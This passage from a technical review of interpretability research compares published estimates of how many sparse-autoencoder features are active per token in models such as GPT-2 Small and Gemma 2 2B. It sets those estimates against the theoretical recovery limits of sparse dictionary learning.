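Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, start from a quantity that anyone can measure, the length of the activation vector. If x = Az and every feature direction has length one, then

‖x‖² = Σ zᵢ² + Σ zᵢzⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, and then x and the unknown list of strengths z have the same length. If every active feature also had strength 1, ‖x‖² would simply be the number of active features.

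Lee and colleagues prove that ‖x‖² and ‖z‖² differ by at most M(m − 1)‖z‖², where M is the largest overlap between two directions. This bound is of little use in practice. Their SAEs have 12,288 latents, so it puts an upper limit on ‖z‖ only if M is below about 0.00008, whereas two random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically overlap by 0.036. With random directions, the error is usually much smaller than the bound because the terms of the second sum mostly cancel. The error's standard deviation is then about √(2/d) times ‖z‖², or 5% at d = 768, however many features are active.

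The length alone still doesn't give the count, because real strengths vary. An activation of length 10 could contain one feature of strength 10, a hundred of strength 1 or ten thousand of strength 0.1. Lee and colleagues get the strengths from an SAE's encoder. Their activation function, top-AFA, works as follows for each activation:

1. It subtracts an offset from x and measures the length of the result.
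2. It computes all the latent strengths and multiplies each by the length of its decoder direction.
3. It sorts them from largest to smallest and adds up their squares one at a time.
4. It stops where the square root of the running total is closest to the length of x, and sets the remaining latents to zero.

An additional loss term, (‖s‖ − ‖x‖)², pushes the SAE to produce latent strengths s of the right overall length.

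They trained such SAEs on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2 Small. With the default weight of 1/32 on the additional loss term, the SAEs used 2,037, 2,067 and 2,104 latents per token, respectively. These counts are more than twice the activation dimension, far above the number at which reconstruction becomes trivial.

On layer 6 in the same study, the reconstruction error of the TopK SAEs used for comparison fell from 0.065 with 32 active latents to 0.009 with 512 and about 0.0002 with 1,024, but did not fall further with more. Top-AFA had about the same error with 2,037 active latents, so its low error can't show whether 2,037 is the right number.

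The weight on the loss term largely determines the result. On layer 6, a weight of 1/16 gave 2,344 active latents and a weight of 1/128 gave 315, with an error of 13%. Across the three layers, the count ranged from 315 to 2,419. Lee and colleagues say top-AFA removes the need to tune k, but they acknowledge that its performance depends on this weight and that they don't know why 1/32 works best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also criticize this dependence and add that the resulting L0 is much higher than most people consider practical.

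Even a perfect encoder would leave two sources of bias. Features that occur together may have directions with a slightly positive overlap. With 100 active features of strength 1 and an average overlap of 0.01, the squared length is 100 + 100 × 99 × 0.01 = 199, so the estimate would be about twice the true number. An average overlap of −0.005 would make it about half the true number. The 5% error above assumes that a feature's direction is unrelated to which features occur with it, which seems doubtful for features such as "Christmas" and "December". In published SAEs, Lee and colleagues found pairs of decoder directions that overlap by more than a loose theoretical limit of √(20 ln m/d), about 0.5 for an SAE of this size, and they regard these dictionaries as unreliable for that reason.

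Weak features cause the opposite problem, because they add almost nothing to the length. If 100 features have strength 1 and another 1,000 have strength 0.1, the squared length is 100 + 10 = 110, and treating all features as equally strong gives 110 active features instead of 1,100. Sorting by strength could in principle find the weak ones, but the 5% random error is about 5.6 units of squared length, as much as 560 weak features contribute. Dense noise also adds to the length, and the method needs additional latents to account for it. Norm-matching may be a reasonable way to check the total strength of an SAE's latents, as Lee and colleagues also do, but it is a poor way to count them.

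### The shortest description

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a scheme for sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. The best SAE is then the one that needs the fewest bits per activation for a given accuracy. For each latent that fires, the sender has to state which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. The cost is at most about

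L0 × (B + log₂ D).

This penalises both extremes. A small dictionary needs many active latents, and a huge one needs many bits to name each of them.

They set a maximum reconstruction error, train a set of SAEs that meet it, and round the latent activations as coarsely as that limit allows. They then calculate how many bits each SAE needs to encode its latents, based on how often the latents take each value, and select the SAE that needs the fewest.

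They apply the formula to a published SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. With B = 7, it needs 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token, while sending the 768 coordinates of the activation takes 5,376 bits. They also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, where only one latent fires at a time. They give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006, because they appear to have multiplied the two terms instead of adding them. The published SAE still needs the fewest bits of the three. They note that the comparison is uneven, since that SAE explains only 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact.

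The L0 of 65 is therefore not an estimate of the true number, because it comes from an SAE that someone else had already trained and not from a search for the best L0. Ayonrinde and colleagues searched for an optimum only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. There, the SAE with the shortest description length had an intermediate L0 and latents that looked like pen strokes. SAEs with more active latents learned small fragments of digits, and sparser ones learned nearly whole digits.

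On language models, the search may not be able to reach an optimum. Combining the cost formula with the error curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives the following costs for SAEs with an error of 0.299.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active latents needed | Bits per token (B = 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 272 | 6,528 |
| 1,048,576 | 83 | 2,241 |
| 16,777,216 | 32 | 992 |

Doubling the dictionary size adds only one bit per active latent and leaves many fewer latents active, so the SAE that needs the fewest bits is the widest one in the fitted range. The L0 chosen this way would depend on how large a dictionary someone can train and how much error they accept.

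Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't select an L0 for a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same reconstruction error. In the table, a dictionary of 131,072 latents reaches an error of 0.299 only at an L0 of 272, so fixing the width and the error also fixes the L0.

The shortest code also doesn't have to use one latent per feature. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider two features, A and B, that are either on or off. An SAE can use one latent for each, or three latents that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, but its code isn't always shorter. If each feature is on 10% of the time and they are independent, the code takes 0.94 bits with two latents and 0.95 with three, so the method finds the right number. If they are instead on together 8% of the time, the code takes 0.94 bits with two latents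 and 0.69 with three. The method then selects the three-latent version, whose average L0 is 0.12, although 0.20 features are active on average. It would therefore undercount active features when they often occur together.

The L0 that the method favours also depends on the code used to send the same information. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that sending the "bird" latent only when "animal" is active takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for other animals. With the shorter code, two latents fire for a bird instead of one.

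*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies the principle to image models, using a dictionary whose latents fire in blocks rather than individually. At a fixed error, the description was shortest for blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best block size fell somewhat as the dictionary grew. If language models also represent many concepts in small blocks, an ordinary SAE might need several latents for one concept, and its L0 would then exceed the number of concepts present.

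### SAEs that choose the number for each token

Several newer sparse autoencoder designs let the number of active latents vary with the input. They could in principle measure how many features each token needs, but in most of them, including BatchTopK, the researcher still sets the average or the range. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats the problem as how to distribute a limited number of token-latent pairings among tokens.

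In *SoftSAE*, a small network takes the activation and outputs how many latents should fire, from 0 to a chosen maximum. Reconstruction nearly always improves with more latents, so the training loss includes a penalty that grows once the average number exceeds a budget, which pushes the average towards that budget. The differences between tokens could be informative, since the network has learned where additional latents help most, but the researcher chooses the overall level by setting the budget.

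*AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025) sets the number of active latents according to how complex the text is. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score passages of 1,024 tokens from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of concepts, then trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activation at the last token. On Pythia-70M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the scores, and a non-linear network did slightly better, at 0.74. A smooth function converts the predicted score into a number of latents between k_min and k_max. On samples ranging from the simplest to the most complex text, their SAE for Pythia-160M used between 103 and 394 latents.

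Yao and colleagues report that this design reconstructs activations better than SAEs with a fixed k on ten language models. This result supports the idea that complex text has more active features, as does Lubana and colleagues' finding that intrinsic dimension rises with position. But the researchers choose the limits k_min and k_max, so the figures of 103 and 394 show how the method distributes its latents within those limits. GPT-4.1-mini's judgement of a passage's complexity also may not match the number of features the language model has active at a token. For example, a plain sentence about a famous person may lead the model to recall many facts.

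The hybrid autoencoder of Lu and colleagues comes closer to inferring the number from the data. It has no sparsity coefficient to tune. During training, the encoder adds random noise to each latent and sets the size of that noise for each input. The noise shrinks to almost nothing in the latents that are needed. The rest become pure noise, which a gate multiplies by nearly zero before it reaches the decoder. Lu and colleagues prove that the best solution recovers the structure of data that lie on several low-dimensional surfaces, including the number of dimensions of each.

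That number equals the count of active features only if each feature varies independently and adds one dimension. A circle is one-dimensional on this definition, although it takes two directions to represent. The theorem also assumes that the data lie exactly on such surfaces. If activations contain dense noise, as the remaining SAE error suggests they might, they fill all d dimensions to some degree. The model must then treat some of the variation as noise, and the amount it treats this way again determines how weak a feature can be and still count.

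### Tuning L0 during training

The procedure that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use to adjust L0 during training worked in toy models but took a lot of manual tuning in real ones. c_dec responds to a change in L0 only after many training steps, so the procedure easily overshoots. The measurements are also noisy, and the slope of c_dec is shallow near the correct L0.

Because too low an L0 can do lasting damage, the procedure has to start with a high L0 and lower it slowly. Its result depends on the starting L0, the learning rate, the limits on each step and the bias towards lower values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report no estimate from it for a language model. If JumpReLU SAEs trained on a language model settled at one L0 over a wide range of penalty coefficients, as they did in the toy model, that L0 would be a more direct measurement than the elbow of c_dec.

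### Estimates by method and model

The table gives the published figures. The figures for Yao and colleagues and for the description-length example reflect settings that the researchers chose, and I list them to distinguish them from the estimates.

| Method | Model and layer | d | Features or latents active per token | What else moves the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow of c_dec, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | 2,304 | about 200, with a long flat stretch above | SAE width, common features |
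| Elbow of c_dec, BatchTopK | Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | 2,048 | about 200 | SAE width, common features |
| Minimum of c_dec, BatchTopK | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | about 200 | one threshold for all latents |
| Minimum of c_dec, JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 2,304 | 250 to 300 | SAE width, common features |
| Peak of sparse probing | Gemma 2 2B, layers 5 and 12; Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | 2,304; 2,048 | about 200 | choice of concepts, number of latents the classifier sees |
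| Norm-matching, default weight | GPT-2 Small, layers 6 to 8 | 768 | 2,037 to 2,104 | overlapping or weak features |
| Norm-matching, all weights | GPT-2 Small, layers 6 to 8 | 768 | 315 to 2,419 | weight on the additional loss term |
| Description length | GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 768 | no optimum found; the example SAE has 65 | accepted error, dictionary size, type of code |
| Complexity probe, Yao and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 768 | 103 to 394, depending on the text | k_min and k_max |

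## Comparison: the estimates against the theoretical limits

To compare the estimates with the theorems, the table expresses them as multiples of √d and as shares of d for four models. It includes some L0 values that trainers chose, because most people use those SAEs. It also gives d/ln d, the most generous form of the near-linear limit, with a single logarithm and a constant of one.

| Model | d | √d | d/ln d | L0 or estimate | Multiple of √d | Share of d |
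|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 28 | 116 | 16 to 64, chosen by trainers | 0.6 to 2.3 | 2% to 8% |
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 28 | 116 | 315 to 2,419, norm-matching | 11 to 87 | 41% to 315% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 45 | 269 | about 200, elbow of c_dec | 4.4 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 48 | 298 | 50, a common choice | 1.0 | 2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 48 | 298 | about 200, elbow of c_dec | 4.2 | 9% |
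| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 48 | 298 | 250 to 300, JumpReLU minimum of c_dec | 5.2 to 6.3 | 11% to 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 64 | 492 | 50, chosen by trainers | 0.8 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 64 | 492 | about 150, L1 penalty | 2.3 | 4% |

Most norm-matching counts exceed d, so no theorem about sparse codes could apply to them, but the method's biases are large enough to explain the excess. The other estimates all lie between about √d/2 and d/ln d.

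### Gemma 2 2B at 50 and at 200

An L0 of 50 is close to √d for Gemma 2 2B, while the estimate of 200 is about four times √d and 9% of d. *SAEBench* (2025) found that no single L0 was best for every task and recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise, which would be about one to three times √d for this model.

The square-root algorithm compares pairs of activations. The interference in that comparison, k/√d, is 1.0 at k = 50 and 4.2 at k = 200, against a signal of 1, so the test is already unreliable at 50 and useless at 200. Reading a feature with its own direction gives interference of √(k/d), which is only 0.15 at k = 50 and 0.29 at k = 200. If 200 is right for Gemma, comparing pairs of activations reveals little, but a feature could still be read with the correct direction.

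At this size the range is narrow, running from 48 to 298, a factor of six. Estimates from the two SAE designs differ by up to a factor of 1.5, and a different cut-off for weak features could move the estimate across much of the range.

A single count also can't show whether k is of order √d or of order d, because these terms describe how k grows with d. At d = 2,304, a count of 200 is about 4.2√d, 0.09d or d^0.68, so it fits all three growth rates equally well.

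### The theorems with their constants and logarithms

The theorem of Arora, Ge and Moitra limits k to c·min(√d/(μ log d), m^(1/2−η)), which becomes √d only when the other factors are dropped. Dividing by log d alone reduces Gemma's limit from 48 to 6.2. For a dictionary of 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.125, which makes μ about 6. This reduces the limit to 1.0 before multiplying by c, a constant specified only as small. Even if μ and c were both 1, the theorem would cover k = 50 only when d reaches about 420,000, and k = 200 only when d reaches about 10 million.

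The part of the limit that depends on m can also matter. With 32,768 features, √m is 181, so two tokens with 200 active features each would share 1.2 features on average by chance. The simplest version of the algorithm, which tests samples in threes, needs k below about m^(2/5), or 64. With a million features, √m would be 1,000 and m^(2/5) would be 251.

Donoho and Elad's condition for a unique code, k < (1 + 1/M)/2, has no logarithm or hidden constant, so it is easier to apply to a real model. Here M is the largest overlap between two directions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, set it beside a bound that Welch proved in 1974, which says how small M can be:

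M² ≥ (m/d − 1)/(m − 1).

For m = 32,768 and d = 2,304, M is at least 0.020. The condition then allows at most 25 active features, so the guarantee cannot cover an L0 of 50, however the directions are arranged. For random directions, M is 0.125 and the condition allows only 4.

The table collects these limits for Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 32,768 features and unspecified constants set to one.

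| Condition | Overlap assumed | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| √d alone | – | 48 |
| Unique code, dictionary known | 0.020, the smallest possible | 25 |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra, main theorem | 0.021 (μ = 1) | 6.2 |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra, weaker assumptions | 0.021 (μ = 1) | 6.9 |
| Unique code, dictionary known | 0.125, random directions | 4 |
| Arora, Ge and Moitra, main theorem | 0.125 (μ = 6) | 1.0 |
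| Arora, Ge and Moitra, weaker assumptions | 0.125 (μ = 6) | 2.8 |

The version with weaker assumptions has a limit of d^(1/4)/√μ, ignoring a small correction in the exponent. This limit is far below √d/(μ log d) for very large d but slightly above it here, so we can learn little from the two growth rates about a model with a few thousand dimensions.

### Overlaps in real decoders

The μ in these theorems describes the model's own dictionary, but researchers can measure overlaps only between SAE decoder directions. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's curves for layer 12 of Gemma, the average absolute overlap is roughly 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.017 for random directions. At the better settings, the decoder directions therefore overlap on average only slightly more than random ones.

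The theorems, however, use the largest overlap between any two dictionary directions. Lee and colleagues found pairs with overlaps above 0.5 in published SAEs, and one such pair limits the guarantee of a unique code to k = 1.

It seems unreasonable to base a guarantee on one bad pair among half a billion, and *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) criticizes M for this reason. It recommends the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap between one direction and any r others. Tropp showed in 2004 that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse code if the Babel function's values at k − 1 and k add up to less than 1. This condition gives a much stronger guarantee for a dictionary with a single bad pair. For random directions at Gemma's size, however, a rough calculation suggests that it raises the guarantee only from 4 active features to 5, because every direction has a handful of fairly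 large overlaps.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite a more lenient result by Wu and Yu, in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of an L1 objective for k up to the order of 1/M². If the constant is one, the limit is 64 for random directions and 4 for a dictionary with an overlap of 0.5. They cite the result for overcomplete dictionaries, although Wu and Yu's theorem is about square ones.

Interference at a given token depends on the overlaps among its active features, which may be larger than the average over all pairs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used Babel scores to measure overlap in SAEs trained on language-model activations. Standard and TopK SAEs learned dictionaries with less total overlap than matching-pursuit SAEs, but often selected more correlated latents at a single token. Even small overlaps add up. If 200 active features of strength 1 had an average overlap of just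 0.005, a quarter of the typical size for random directions, the other 199 would add about 1.0 to each feature's reading, as much as the feature itself. A fixed offset could remove only the part of this interference that is the same at every token.

SAE training may produce some of this overlap. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using 20 active latents per token and a penalty on the squared overlaps between decoder directions. They then adapted the language model to the SAE. The overlaps shrank steadily as the penalty increased from zero, while the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems did not change significantly. They conclude that SAE features do not become nearly orthogonal unless training pushes them to. Because the language model had also changed, the experiment doesn't show how much the original model's features overlapped.

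### The effective dimension of activations

All of these limits assume that activations use all d dimensions. If they occupied far fewer, the same k would be a much larger fraction of the dimensions in use. Published measurements of the number of dimensions in use, called the effective dimension, range from about 1% to 90% of d.

At the high end, *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found an effective rank of about 90% of d for the residual stream and about 60% for attention-layer outputs in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. The singular values are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal directions, so the effective rank equals d when all directions vary equally. Using 90%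 of Gemma's d instead of all of it lowers √d only from 48 to 46.

At the low end, Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained models of GPT-2 Small's size and measured the participation ratio of the residual stream,

(Σ λᵢ)²/Σ λᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. It fell to about 10 in the middle of the network and rose to 70 or more at the last layer, out of 768 dimensions.

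Much of the difference comes from the formulas. The participation ratio squares the variances, so a few strong directions dominate it, while the effective rank uses standard deviations and gives weak directions much more weight. If the variance of the i-th strongest of 2,304 directions is proportional to 1/i, the participation ratio is 42 (2% of d) and the effective rank is about 1,780 (77%). Wang and colleagues also left out activations of extreme length, which can inflate the variance along a few directions.

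The participation ratio is the relevant measure for comparing pairs of activations. Let x and x′ be independent activations with mean zero and covariance C, whose eigenvalues are the λᵢ. The average of ⟨x, x′⟩² is Σ λᵢ² and the average squared length of x is Σ λᵢ, so the typical size of the inner product, as a fraction of the squared length, is one over the square root of the participation ratio. With k active features of strength 1, the squared length is about k and a shared feature adds 1 to the inner product, so the comparison can detect a shared feature only if k is well below the square root of the participation ratio. That square root is √d when all directions vary equally, but for Oskin's models it is about 3 in the middle layers and 8 at the end.

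An algorithm can avoid this problem by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance, which makes the participation ratio equal to d. Rescaling also changes the overlaps between features and amplifies any noise in the weak directions, so it helps only if those directions carry signal. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that they do by rebuilding activations from the strongest directions and running the language model on the result. For the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, recovering 99% of the loss required 96.9% of the dimensions. For attention outputs it required 39.1%, or about 1,600 of the 4,096 dimensions, which lowers the square root of the dimension from 64 to 40.

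*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations by comparing the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It covered six models with d from 768 to 2,048, and each model's highest estimate across layers was between 19 and 22, which is 1–3% of d.

If every active feature varied in strength independently, the intrinsic dimension would approximate k, and these models would all be below their square-root thresholds of 28 to 45. But the method tends to underestimate high dimensions, because filling a high-dimensional neighbourhood takes very many samples. The nearest neighbours of a token may also have quite different active features, and a feature that is only on or off adds no dimension. So the result is weak evidence that k is only about 20.

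### Growth across model sizes

Measuring k in models of different sizes would show whether it grows in proportion to √d or nearly in proportion to d. The table gives the values of k expected in each case if Gemma 2 2B has 200 active features. The smallest and largest sizes in the table are those of the Gemma 3 models.

| d | k if it grows as √d | k if it grows as d |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 105 | 56 |
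| 768 | 115 | 67 |
| 2,048 | 189 | 178 |
| 2,304 | 200 | 200 |
| 4,096 | 267 | 356 |
| 5,376 | 305 | 467 |

The two models for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an elbow near 200 are too close in size to show whether the elbow scales with √d or d. The two predictions for Llama 3.2 1B differ by only 11 features, much less than the uncertainty in reading an elbow off a curve. A sweep on models with 640 and 5,376 dimensions would be much more informative. A roughly threefold rise in the elbow between them would favour √d, and an eightfold rise would favour d. The open Gemma 3 suite can't provide this sweep because McDougall and colleagues set the same L0 targets for all five sizes.

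Such a sweep would also have to account for SAE width. A larger model probably represents more features, so if all the SAEs had the same width, k could seem to grow more slowly than it does. Larger models have also learned more than small ones, so k might grow even if d did not.

The closest published evidence is from Gao and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 active latents per token, larger models needed more latents in total to reach the same reconstruction error, and error fell more slowly as the SAE got wider. This would happen if larger models had more features active at once, since 32 latents would then cover a smaller share of them. It would also happen if larger models stored more features but had the same number active, or if they had more dense noise. An experiment that fixes the number of active latents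 can't distinguish these cases.

Their probing score for GPT-2 Small puts the best L0 below 512, which is compatible with both 67 and 115.

Measurements of intrinsic dimension conflict on whether it grows with d. The peak of 19 to 22 hardly changed between 768 and 2,048 dimensions, which fits neither prediction. *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) found that in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, intrinsic dimension increased with model size. From 410 million parameters upwards it stayed at about 2% of d, so it grew in proportion to d. But token embeddings are the fixed vectors with which a model starts processing each token. They contain no features from context, so the result may not carry over to activations in later layers.

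### When a condition fails and when recovery fails

If Gemma has 200 active features per token, it violates the condition of the square-root theorem. SAEs might still find its features, because the theorem only gives a sufficient condition for one algorithm. In the 50-feature toy model, SAEs recovered every feature with k slightly above √d. An L0 below √d would not show that SAEs succeed, since the theorem isn't about SAE training.

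The compressed-sensing simulations of Barin-Pacela and colleagues are more informative about failure, because they show where a method stops working. Their limit of about 230 active features for Gemma assumed a dictionary of 32,768 features, and with a million features it drops to about 130. So if layer 12 had a million features in random directions and 200 were active at each token, basis pursuit would probably fail even with the correct dictionary. For it to succeed, the estimate of 200 would have to be too high, the dictionary smaller, or the features easier to decode than random ones. The last is plausible, because some features are much more common than others, and a decoder that used these frequencies could rule out many unlikely combinations.

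There is also direct evidence that SAEs don't recover a unique dictionary. Miller and colleagues cite two studies: Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different features, and Leask and colleagues rebuilt the features of one SAE from a smaller set found by a second SAE. One would expect these results if k were too high for recovery. They would also follow from an L0 that is too low, features that occur together, absorption or too little training data, so the results don't show that the square-root threshold is responsible. One could test this by checking whether SAEs with different random starts agree more in layers or models where k/√d is smaller, with each SAE trained near its best L0.

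### Algorithms that could cover 200 active features

For Gemma, d/200 is 11.5 and ln d is 7.7. A limit of the form d/polylog(d), with all constants set to one, therefore allows k = 200 only if the polylog term is at most about (ln d)^1.2. If the term is (ln d)^2, the limit is 38.

The quasipolynomial algorithm of Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues has a limit of this form, with an unspecified power of the logarithm. If that limit did cover 200 active features and the running time were d^(log₂ d), the algorithm would take about 4 × 10³⁷ steps. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's limit for random sets is d^(2/3), or 174, which is slightly below 200, and corrections lower it further.

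The sum-of-squares method of Barak and colleagues covers 200 active features in polynomial time if the δ in its limit of d^(1−δ) is at most 0.32. But even a modest version, with polynomials of degree 8, would need a matrix with a row for every product of four coordinates, which is about 1.2 trillion rows for 2,304 dimensions. The faster version by Ma, Shi and Steurer also covers this sparsity. Both methods need the dictionary size m to be proportional to d, and a dictionary of 32,768 features is 14 times as large as Gemma's d.

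Sun and colleagues' algorithm for square dictionaries might also cover 200 active features, but its guarantee requires far more than d⁸ samples, and d⁸ is about 8 × 10²⁶ for Gemma.

Novikov and White's algorithm comes closest to suiting a language model, but its limit of about d/log⁶(d) active features is only 0.01 for Gemma. The theorem also requires B√k·log d/√d to be below 1/8, where B is an unspecified constant. With B = 1, this expression is 0.16 at k = 1, so the theorem would not cover even one active feature.

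Someone could still run the algorithm outside its guarantee. In the worst case it needs d⁴ samples, which for Gemma is about 28 trillion activations, roughly 700 times the 40 billion tokens on which Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE. Novikov and White think a better analysis could lower this to d³, or about 12 billion, which is feasible. But near the largest allowed k, the algorithm would need d¹⁰ steps, about 4 × 10³³. Novikov and White's results suggest that a k close to √d needs only d samples, up to logarithmic factors, so k = 200 might need far fewer samples than the worst case.
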